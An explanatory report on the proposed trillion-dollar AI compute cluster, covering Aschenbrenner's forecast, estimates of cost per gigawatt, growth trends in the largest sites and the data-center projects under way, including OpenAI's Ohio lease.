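# Trillion-dollar AI compute clusters: cost, supply, finance, and whether chips are sold or rented

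## What is a trillion-dollar AI compute cluster, and who proposed building one?

A trillion-dollar AI compute cluster is a group of computer chips that can work together to train one AI model and would cost at least a trillion US dollars to build. No company has built one. The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), published *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that such a cluster would be built around 2030. Companies have since announced data-center projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Most headlines that mention trillions, however, refer to sums that would not be spent on a single cluster.

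### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large grids of numbers. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which got their name when their main job was drawing video-game images. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, then the company's newest chip, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

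A data center is a building or campus that houses chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The industry measures data centers by power, usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A cluster is a set of chips with a network fast enough for all of them to share one training job. A company's fleet is every AI chip it owns or rents, and it can be many times larger than the company's biggest cluster. Meta bought 350,000 H100s, but by Aschenbrenner's account only about 45,000 of them were in its largest training clusters in 2024. Most of the others ran finished models for users, which is called inference.

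Before a model can be used for inference, a developer trains it by feeding it huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Developers learned that models improve at a fairly predictable rate as they get larger and are trained on more data with more arithmetic, so spending more produced a better model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI. For frontier language models since 2020, the factor is about 5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as of November 2026. Larger clusters have probably contributed most to the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of it to longer runs.

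GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, was one exception to this pattern. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Had it followed that trend, the main stage of its training alone would have needed about 10^27 operations, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's records when it compiled the figure.

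### Who makes what

No company produces a cluster alone. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD design the circuits but own no chip factories. A foundry, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), etches the circuits into silicon. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, supply the stacks of fast memory that sit beside each processor, and a step called packaging joins the memory to the processor. A data-center developer finds land and a power connection and puts up the building. A cloud company then fills it with chips and rents out time on them. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and younger specialists such as CoreWeave are called neoclouds. The last company in the chain is the frontier developer, which trains the most capable models and often owns few of the chips it uses.

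Some firms fill several of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs), runs its own data centers, rents capacity to outsiders and trains the Gemini models. OpenAI has relied on partners. In the American projects it announced in September 2025, Oracle was to oversee construction and finance them with the Japanese investor SoftBank, while OpenAI had committed to pay Oracle $30 billion a year for computing services, according to *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, a report from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI.

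Much of the spending on a large cluster goes to Nvidia. Aschenbrenner cites an analysis in which GPUs make up about 40% of the full cost and Nvidia's networking equipment another 13%. Excluding the cost of capital, Nvidia's share is a little over 60%.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

His forecast starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022, and applies a constant growth rate to the end of the decade.

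| Year | Compute, relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | 10 | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | 100 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| ~2028 | 1,000 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
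| ~2030 | 10,000 | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The growth rate is half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of a bit more than three (the square root of ten). That is a factor of ten every two years, and ten thousand over the eight years from 2022 to 2030.

Aschenbrenner's starting cost is that of GPT-4's cluster, which he estimates at about $500 million. He rejects the usual figure of about $100 million for training GPT-4 because it covers only a few months' rent on the chips. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, he argues, and a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He calculates the cost of having the cluster in two ways. Public estimates put it at about 25,000 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100, which comes to roughly $500 million at a dollar per chip-hour over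 two to three years. Alternatively, 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each come to $250 million, and the chips are about half of a cluster's cost, so the total is again $500 million.

At constant prices, ten thousand times that cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner arrives at $1 trillion by assuming that the computing power a dollar buys improves by about 35% a year. That rate gives a total somewhat below his figure. Over eight years it compounds to a factor of eleven, which lowers the cost to about $450 billion, and over the six years from 2024 it compounds to a factor of six, which lowers it to about $830 billion. He adds that builders will have to pay for new power plants where they once used existing ones, which would raise the cost. He also allows that a trillion dollars might buy three times the compute in his last row. He presents the table as a rough estimate, and it is accurate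 to within a factor of a few.

The power column also uses a round number, 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent for the whole site. An H100 draws 700 watts, and an outside estimate he cites puts the figure at 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage included, but he allows for some gain in efficiency. A hundred million H100-equivalents would need 100 GW, or 876 terawatt-hours over a year, compared with annual US production of about 4,250 terawatt-hours. If chips become much more efficient than he expects, he thinks developers would use the gain for more compute and draw the same power.

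Aschenbrenner's assumption that clusters grow by half an order of magnitude a year has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's factor of 5 is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but it measures whole training runs, which can also grow by lasting longer. Epoch AI attributes a third of that growth to longer runs, which leaves a little under 0.5 for the cluster itself. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, so the agreement is rough. This is evidence about the early rows of the table. The later rows require a trillion dollars and a fifth of a country's electricity, and the growth rate doesn't show that either is available.

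Aschenbrenner also forecast annual AI investment worldwide, separately from the cost of the largest single cluster. He expected about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Spending has exceeded that forecast, with Epoch AI describing AI capital expenditure in 2026 as already approaching $1 trillion a year. That money is spread across thousands of buildings and many rival companies, and most of the chips run products. He thought a cluster of about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most cognitive work). The trillion-dollar cluster would be for whatever came after, or for AGI itself if it proved harder than expected.

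### The two plans of early 2024

Aschenbrenner supported his numbers with two press reports from the preceding months. In March 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing three people who had taken part in the private talks, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were drawing up plans for "Stargate", a supercomputer with millions of AI chips that would cost up to $100 billion. Stargate was to launch in 2028 as the last of five phases. A fourth-phase machine costing about $10 billion would come around 2026, and an expansion of Stargate by 2030 might need as much as 5 GW, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. Microsoft would probably pay, though one source said its decision would depend partly on whether OpenAI could make its models significantly more capable.

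The plan was still under discussion, and no contract had been reported. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters only that the company was always planning its next generation of infrastructure. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, compared the $100 billion cost with the several hundred million dollars that Microsoft had spent on the clusters for GPT-4, and noted that it was more than three times the company's entire capital expenditure in 2023. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the project the second-worst AI investment in history, after self-driving cars. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that industries that need this much capital, such as mining and oil, tend to end up with a few dominant firms and heavy regulation.

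In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a larger and vaguer project. It wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project that might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were $527 billion, according to the article's opening as copied by OODA Loop (2024). *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) collected objections to the project, including the water and rare minerals it would consume and the charge that it was showmanship.

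None of that money was for a single cluster. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would together have built chip foundries so that the world could make more AI chips. A later *New York Times* account, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), reports that Altman told TSMC's executives he wanted 36 new chip plants and additional data centers, at a cost of $7 trillion over many years. At $43 billion each, the newspaper's highest price, 36 plants would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have gone to the data centers and everything else.

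In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion, though he defended the reasoning behind large sums. He argued that people buy one phone each however cheap phones become, but he expected the use of computing to keep rising as its price fell, as it does with energy. By September 2024, OpenAI described its plans as on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. It was then proposing 5 GW data centers to the White House, each with 2 million AI chips and costing $100 billion.

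### Three things the phrase can mean

The $100 billion and the $7 trillion belong to different categories, and later reports have blurred the distinction further. In the strictest sense, a trillion-dollar cluster is a single campus where all the chips are close together. Stargate, as first reported, was a plan for such a campus at a tenth of the cost. About a year and a half later, The Information wrote that most of OpenAI's main competitors were asking developers for single campuses of 8 to 10 GW, a scale at which nobody had yet built. By comparison, Microsoft's entire cloud business ran on about 5 GW at the end of 2023.

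A trillion-dollar cluster could also be one training system spread over several sites, with enough network capacity between them to train the same model. Aschenbrenner treats this as a key uncertainty in his forecast, since 100 GW would be far easier to find in a hundred places than in one. The system would still be a cluster because all the chips would be used for a single training run.

The third meaning is everything a company plans to spend on computing over several years, and trillion-dollar figures are already common in this sense. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated that OpenAI's plans in the autumn of 2025 came to about 20 GW and $1 trillion, at around $50 billion per gigawatt, which is five times the cost per gigawatt in Aschenbrenner's last row. The plans covered sites in several American states and abroad, for products as well as training. They included a new Stargate, a $500 billion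 venture with Oracle and SoftBank that OpenAI had begun in January 2025. It reused the supercomputer's name but consisted of 20 data centers. Because this kind of spending is spread across many sites, it could reach several trillion dollars without anyone owning a trillion-dollar cluster.

On any of the three meanings, a large part of the money goes to the companies that design the chips, which can either sell them or rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes between how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it. A buyer owns the chips and decides where they run and for whom. A cloud customer only pays to use them, and the owner can refuse to renew. Nvidia built its business on sales, while Google for years kept its TPUs in its own data centers and rented out time on them. Besides whether anyone can build the trillion-dollar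 cluster, there is therefore the question of whether the designers of its chips will sell them or keep them and charge for their use.

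## How much computing capacity would a trillion dollars buy?

At late-2026 costs, a trillion dollars would buy about 26 GW of AI data centers, roughly a quarter of the 100 GW in the last row of Aschenbrenner's table. Other recent cost estimates give 17 to 37 GW. The estimates differ partly because they use different prices, but also because they include different things in the cost and do not all define a gigawatt the same way.

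### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centers as of December 2026, gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. About $26 billion of the cost is for servers and the network that joins them, and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works such as substations.

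A gigawatt of IT power needs more than a gigawatt of supply, because cooling and power conversion also use electricity. To estimate a site's peak draw, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for most other operators. The same data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT power is about 1.14 times server power, which makes this $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate had hardly changed. A trillion dollars buys the same data centers whether their capacity is given as 23 GW of server power, 26 GW of IT power or 33 GW of site power.

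These figures leave out power plants. In a related model of a typical 1 GW site, Epoch AI assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid and notes that generating it on site would probably cost more.

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for the bank Goldman Sachs, do include new power supply. Their inputs, published in May 2026, imply a cost of about $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power. They assume Nvidia's Rubin chip, the generation after the Blackwell chips in most new sites, at $80,500 per GPU including its share of the server, and 3,000 watts each. One gigawatt then runs 333,000 GPUs, which cost $26.8 billion. The building costs $15 million per megawatt, or $15 billion. New generating capacity at $2,500 per kilowatt, for a site that draws 1.2 GW in all, adds $3 billion. Building costs are rising from about $10 million per megawatt for older cloud data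 centers, and Lee and Greenbaum report market estimates of $15 million to $20 million for the next generation. The assumed cost of power is also higher than in 2024, when *Situational Awareness* put 100 GW of gas-fired plants at about $100 billion, or $1 billion per gigawatt.

Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles AI servers, has a similar total for Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn expects a 1 GW site to need 3,557 racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32 billion, and everything else would bring the total to as much as $47 billion. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's current ones do, the racks cost $126,000 per GPU, over 50% more than in the Goldman Sachs inputs. The totals are still similar because Foxconn fits fewer GPUs into a gigawatt.

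An older estimate is needed to separate the cost of the chips from that of the other hardware. In autumn 2025, the research firm Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion and attributed about 39% of it, or about $13.7 billion, to GPUs, as the personal blog Techflie (2025) reported. That share is close to the one in the H100 analysis that Aschenbrenner used. The networking figure in the table below also comes from that analysis.

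ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a US building cost of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, excluding hardware. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned web page whose reliability is hard to judge, gives a central estimate of $12.5 million per megawatt and divides it into structure, electrical equipment and cooling. Its total is close to Epoch AI's, which is some reason to trust the breakdown. Together, these sources give a rough cost for one gigawatt.

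| Part | Cost per GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | ~$14 billion | Bernstein's 39% of $35 billion |
| Networking | ~$4.5 billion | 13% share from the H100 analysis |
| Other server hardware | ~$8 billion | Remainder of Epoch AI's $26 billion |
| Building shell and land | $2.5–4 billion | *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* |
| Electrical equipment | $4–8 billion | Same |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion upward | Same |
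| New power plants, if needed | ~$3 billion | Lee and Greenbaum |

### From dollars to gigawatts

The conversion itself is one division, a trillion dollars by the cost of a gigawatt.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | GW for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2030 row | $10 billion | 100 |
| A large cluster of 2024 ($4 billion, 150 MW) | $27 billion | 37 |
| Epoch AI, site power | $30 billion | 33 |
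| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | 29 |
| Epoch AI, IT power | $38 billion | 26 |
| Lee and Greenbaum's inputs | $45 billion | 22 |
| Foxconn, Rubin | up to $47 billion | 21 |
| Ohio project, as reported ($500 billion, 10 GW) | $50 billion | 20 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 17–20 |

Nvidia's own figure comes from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a November 2025 Investing.com article that compares it with Bernstein's.

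Aschenbrenner's figure is far from the others because he assumed that compute would get cheaper every year but kept the power per H100-equivalent fixed. The cost in his table therefore falls from $50 billion per gigawatt in the first row to $10 billion in the last. In practice, chips' computing power per watt has risen about as fast as their computing power per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so it applies the same cost per watt to every site. At today's prices, $10 billion would not even pay for the building and utility works of a 1 GW site. The first row, however, agrees well with current estimates. With 1,400 watts per H100-equivalent instead of his 1,000, GPT-4's cluster would have cost about $36 billion per gigawatt.

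The other rows differ partly because they use different chip generations. The 2024 cluster ran on H100s in a comparatively simple air-cooled building, while Rubin racks need liquid cooling and far denser power delivery. The rows also differ partly because of what the buyer has to supply, since a company that finds spare grid capacity doesn't have to pay for power plants. The Ohio figure is the reported cost of a whole project, and such announcements rarely list what the money covers.

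The chip maker's profit is a large part of all these totals. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data-center GPUs, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, at roughly 75%. At that margin, Bernstein's numbers imply that Nvidia's gross profit on GPUs alone is about $10 billion of every $35 billion gigawatt, or some $290 billion of a trillion dollars. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's calculation that the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks with custom chips sold at margins of around 50%, which would raise Bernstein's 29 GW to about 34 GW. If a buyer could get the GPUs at cost, a gigawatt would come to about $25 billion and a trillion dollars would buy 40 GW. Nobody sells GPUs at cost, but a company that designs its own chips avoids some of the markup.

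### From gigawatts to computing capacity

A gigawatt of newer chips performs more computation than a gigawatt of older ones, so the number of H100-equivalents a trillion dollars buys depends on when it is spent. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now use for most frontier training.

Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is a useful example because the company has disclosed the type and number of its chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power in November at 946 MW. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each H100-equivalent costs about $33,000, including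 its share of the building, and a trillion dollars buys around 30 million of them.

The ratio of computing capacity to power varies between sites. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, should have 1.7 million H100-equivalents on about 1.9 GW in 2028. At that ratio, a trillion dollars would buy 23 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million on about 1.6 GW in the same year, and at that ratio a trillion dollars would buy about 60 million. Hyperion would have 2.5 times as much computing capacity per watt as New Carlisle, a larger difference than the spread in all estimates of cost per gigawatt since 2024. Both ratios are projections for unfinished sites, and Hyperion's combines an estimate from June with one from November.

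Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the energy efficiency of the leading systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. If the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises at that rate for four years from Colossus 2's level, a gigawatt will hold about 3.7 million in mid-2030. If the cost per watt also stays flat, a trillion dollars would then buy 26 GW and about 98 million H100-equivalents, close to the 100 million in Aschenbrenner's last row. His forecast of compute per dollar may therefore prove about right, but his power figure is about four times what a trillion dollars would buy. If Rubin-class and later sites cost $45 billion per gigawatt, the total would be about 83 million H100-equivalents.

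At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100 GW cluster, which would need a fifth of US electricity, would cost $3.8 trillion. One trillion dollars would buy only about 26 GW.

### How fast the largest clusters have grown

The 1.34 comes from the most systematic public study of how large AI clusters have grown, which Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus that can train large models and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, which is close to the strict meaning of a cluster. They ran automated web searches over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked every candidate by hand. They also added entries from existing lists and company announcements.

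The dataset contains about 500 systems. To measure trends, the researchers kept the 389 that they were confident had begun operating, and fitted exponential curves to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. Where an owner had not published a cost, the researchers estimated it from the number of chips and their prices, plus the cost of processors and network switches. These estimates exclude the building and any power generation.

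| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolated to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (H100-equivalents) | 2.5× | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power, whole site | 2.0× | 300 MW | 9 GW |

Colossus, xAI's first large cluster in Tennessee, was the leading system when Pilz and colleagues wrote. Performance grew 2.5 times a year while cost grew 1.9 times, because each chip became about 1.6 times as fast each year. Compute per dollar therefore rose about 32% a year. Pilz and colleagues allow about $10 billion per gigawatt for the data center, which adds $90 billion to the 2030 system and brings it to $290 billion. Aschenbrenner's table has a cluster of over $1 trillion in the same year, with five times the compute and eleven times the power. Both forecasts are for the same kind of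 system, and most of the gap arises because Aschenbrenner multiplied compute by more than three each year, while the compute of actual systems grew 2.5 times a year.

The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one missed system can shift a trend. The hardware costs are also uncertain, and the authors estimate that they are within a factor of three of the true figure in 90% of cases. The authors expected power to constrain the trend well before chips or money did.

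### What has happened since

Growth has been faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year between August 2024 and May 2026. That rate rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI randomly varied the inputs to allow for measurement error, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. The older rate of 2.5 is inside that range, so the apparent acceleration may be partly noise. Capacity itself is more clearly ahead of the extrapolation by Pilz and colleagues, which gave 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 at the end of May.

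Power capacity has also grown faster than the earlier study projected. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with every 13 months in the earlier study. In November 2026 the largest site was New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. The earlier study's extrapolation did not reach 1 GW until June 2027, even with cooling included.

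The comparison is imperfect, since Epoch AI measures whole data centers and an owner can divide one among many jobs.

Growth has also paused. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when new campuses in Iowa and Louisiana would bring the record back to trend. The largest site by planned power is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The earlier extrapolation reached 2 GW in June 2028. If current plans stay on schedule, most of the lead that builders had gained by 2026 will be gone by 2028.

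### When the trend reaches a trillion dollars

At $38 billion per gigawatt, New Carlisle's current capacity would cost about $39 billion. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, quoted $35 billion for the site from Epoch AI's database in May 2026. Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion when complete. Colossus cost about $10 billion in March 2025, including its building. If the cost per watt stays flat, the cost of the largest site doubles as often as its power does, so projecting from each of these costs gives a date when the largest site would reach $1 trillion.

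| Starting point | Cost then | Cost doubles every | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | ~$10 billion | 13 months | mid-2032 |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | ~$39 billion | 10 months | autumn 2030 |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | ~$39 billion | 13 months | late 2031 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | ~$86 billion | 10 months | spring 2031 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | ~$86 billion | 13 months | early 2032 |
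| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | ~$86 billion | 24 months | mid-2035 |

The only row that matches Aschenbrenner's date of 2030 requires growth to continue through 2027 without the pause Epoch AI expects. Extending the trend from the sites companies are building implies 2031 or 2032.

The cost per gigawatt has little effect on that date. A cost of $50 billion instead of $38 billion brings it forward by four or five months. Pilz and colleagues say their cost for Colossus could be wrong by up to a factor of three, but even that would move the date by less than two years, because a factor of three is only about one and a half doublings. The growth rate matters much more. Their 90% interval for growth in cost, a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 a year, puts the date anywhere from mid-2031 to early 2033, and a doubling time of two years pushes it to the mid-2030s.

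The early 2030s are better read as the earliest plausible date for a trillion-dollar cluster than as the expected one, because the cost of the largest site has been growing much faster than total AI spending is forecast to grow. Lee and Greenbaum use Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales to estimate worldwide AI capital spending at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. New Carlisle's $39 billion cost, which is spread over several years of construction, equals about 5% of the 2026 total. A trillion-dollar cluster would equal more than 60% of the 2031 total. The cost of the largest site can double every year for a while by taking a larger share of industry spending, but not for long if total spending takes about five years to double. Unless total spending grows much faster than this baseline, which is possible since such forecasts have often been too low, growth in the cost of the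 largest site will slow before it reaches a trillion dollars.

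## How large are the projects under way?

The largest AI data centers running in November 2026 had about 1 GW of IT power each. At current costs, the buildings and chips for one that size cost roughly $40 billion. The largest project under contract, in Pike County, Ohio, would have 8 GW and might cost $500 billion, but its developer had not started building it.

### The sites

The table gives capacity as IT power. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's ranking of November 2026. The last two rows are projects of SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls. Their capacity figures come from Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's stock-market filing of November 19. Costs marked with a tilde are the capacity multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt.

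| Site | Owner | Tenant | Planned GW | Operating GW | Cost | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1.93 (2028) | 1.04 | $35 billion in May; ~$73 billion complete | Nov 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1.53 (2027) | 0.95 | $58 billion complete | Nov 2026; cost Aug 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (chips) | OpenAI | under 1.53 | 0.82 | ~$31 billion for the part running | Nov 2026 |
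| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft | 2.26 (2028) | under 0.82 | ~$86 billion complete | Nov 2026 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle (chips) | OpenAI | 1.75 (2028) | under 0.82 | ~$67 billion complete | Nov 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Joint venture of Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl | Meta | 1.63 (2028) | under 0.82 | ~$62 billion complete | Nov 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (buildings) | OpenAI | 0.75 | 0 | ~$29 billion complete | Nov 2026 |
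| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy (buildings) | OpenAI | 8.0 (2032) | 0 | up to $500 billion | Nov 2026; cost Aug 2026 |

Entries that begin with "under" are upper limits. Abilene is not among the five sites with the most planned capacity, so its planned capacity must be below Colossus 2's. Fairwater, New Mexico and Hyperion are not among the three largest running sites, so each must have less running capacity than Abilene, and Hyperion may have far less.

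New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 in power is too small to mean much. The two estimates differ by only 10%, and Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first in computing capacity. It estimated Colossus 2's power at 946 MW in both September and November, so the site seems not to have grown in the autumn. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to have 1.82 million H100-equivalents when complete.

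The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking add up to 9.1 GW. The planned Ohio site alone would have nearly as much, but it is not in the ranking because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started.

Anthropic uses the two largest running sites. It added SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in June 2026, although the two companies compete. It now wants capacity it controls more directly. *Anthropic Says It's Building Its Own Data Centers* (finanzen.at, 2026) describes the plan in the company's October filing for a stock-market listing. Partner companies will buy the land, secure the power, and build and run the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. It has committed to $125.2 billion in lease payments over five years, before interest, spread over several facilities.

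All eight sites are in the United States. Epoch AI examined a site in China, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### The Ohio project

The Pike County campus is on and around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed uranium-enrichment plant near Piketon. The US Department of Energy, which controls the plant, announced the project on March 20, 2026, and SoftBank's chairman spoke at a groundbreaking ceremony that day. Newsday (2026) reported a plan for a 10 GW data center and up to 10 GW of new power generation. By June, OpenAI was in advanced talks to lease the campus, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI Signs 10 GW Ohio Data Center Lease, Utica Gas Wins Big* (2026). Reports in July described a 10 GW project costing over $500 billion.

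The companies announced the lease on August 17. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia will supply all the AI chips. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the value of the first buildings.

Several news outlets reported that OpenAI had leased 10 GW and others reported 8 GW, but the companies' own documents support 8 GW. OpenAI (2026) describes its agreement as one for "approximately 8 gigawatts-IT", and SB Energy's November filing also gives 8.0 GW. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a press release from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gives 10 GW for the data center and 8 IT-GW for OpenAI's lease.

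Most likely, 10 GW is the electricity supply for the whole campus, including cooling, and 8 GW is what reaches the computers. The ratio is 1.25, close to the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. The first phase has a similar ratio of about 1.18. OpenAI's statement gives 4.25 GW of IT power for that phase, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of around 5 GW.

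The number of buildings gives another check. A term sheet dated November 18, which Pike County (2026) released for public comment, allows up to 17 buildings. According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a close reading of the companies' filings, Nvidia's guarantees for the first phase cover nine. Eight gigawatts over 17 buildings and 4.25 GW over nine both come to 0.47 GW per building, so the 17 buildings almost certainly account for the whole 8 GW, leaving none for a further 2 GW of computers.

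The cost is less certain. Nelson wrote in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* that the companies had not released a figure, and cited a *New York Times* report of as much as $500 billion. As a rough check, SB Energy's filing says the company expects to spend $173 billion on data centers over about six years, for 8.8 GW in all. If each gigawatt costs the same, Ohio's share is about $157 billion. That pays for everything up to and including the racks, while the tenant supplies the servers and chips. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, one full set of hardware would add $208 billion, bringing the total to about $365 billion.

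The higher figure probably includes replacing some of the chips. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia and OpenAI were separately discussing finance for chip purchases of up to $350 billion over the life of the project. Adding SB Energy's $157 billion gives $507 billion. Chips rarely stay competitive for 20 years, so a tenant with a 20-year lease will have to buy more than one generation. The $365 billion figure is better for comparing this site with others at the time they open.

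OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly on existing power lines, and the full 8 GW by 2032. Nvidia expects its first guarantee to take effect in the financial year that begins on January 31, 2028, which is consistent with that schedule. Reaching 8 GW on time would mean adding an average of 1.8 GW a year after 2028, more than Colossus 2 will have in total when complete. Everything after the first 800 MW also depends on new power plants and transmission lines.

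Eight months after the groundbreaking, the November filing still classed the 8 GW as contracted but not under construction. The county expected work to begin in 2026, but it was still asking for comments on the term sheet before signing an agreement with SB Energy. Under the draft term sheet, payments in place of property taxes would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings, and less if it builds fewer. OpenAI starts paying rent only when capacity is ready, and it says the development is conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The signed lease is therefore much weaker evidence that 8 GW will be built than a half-built site would be.

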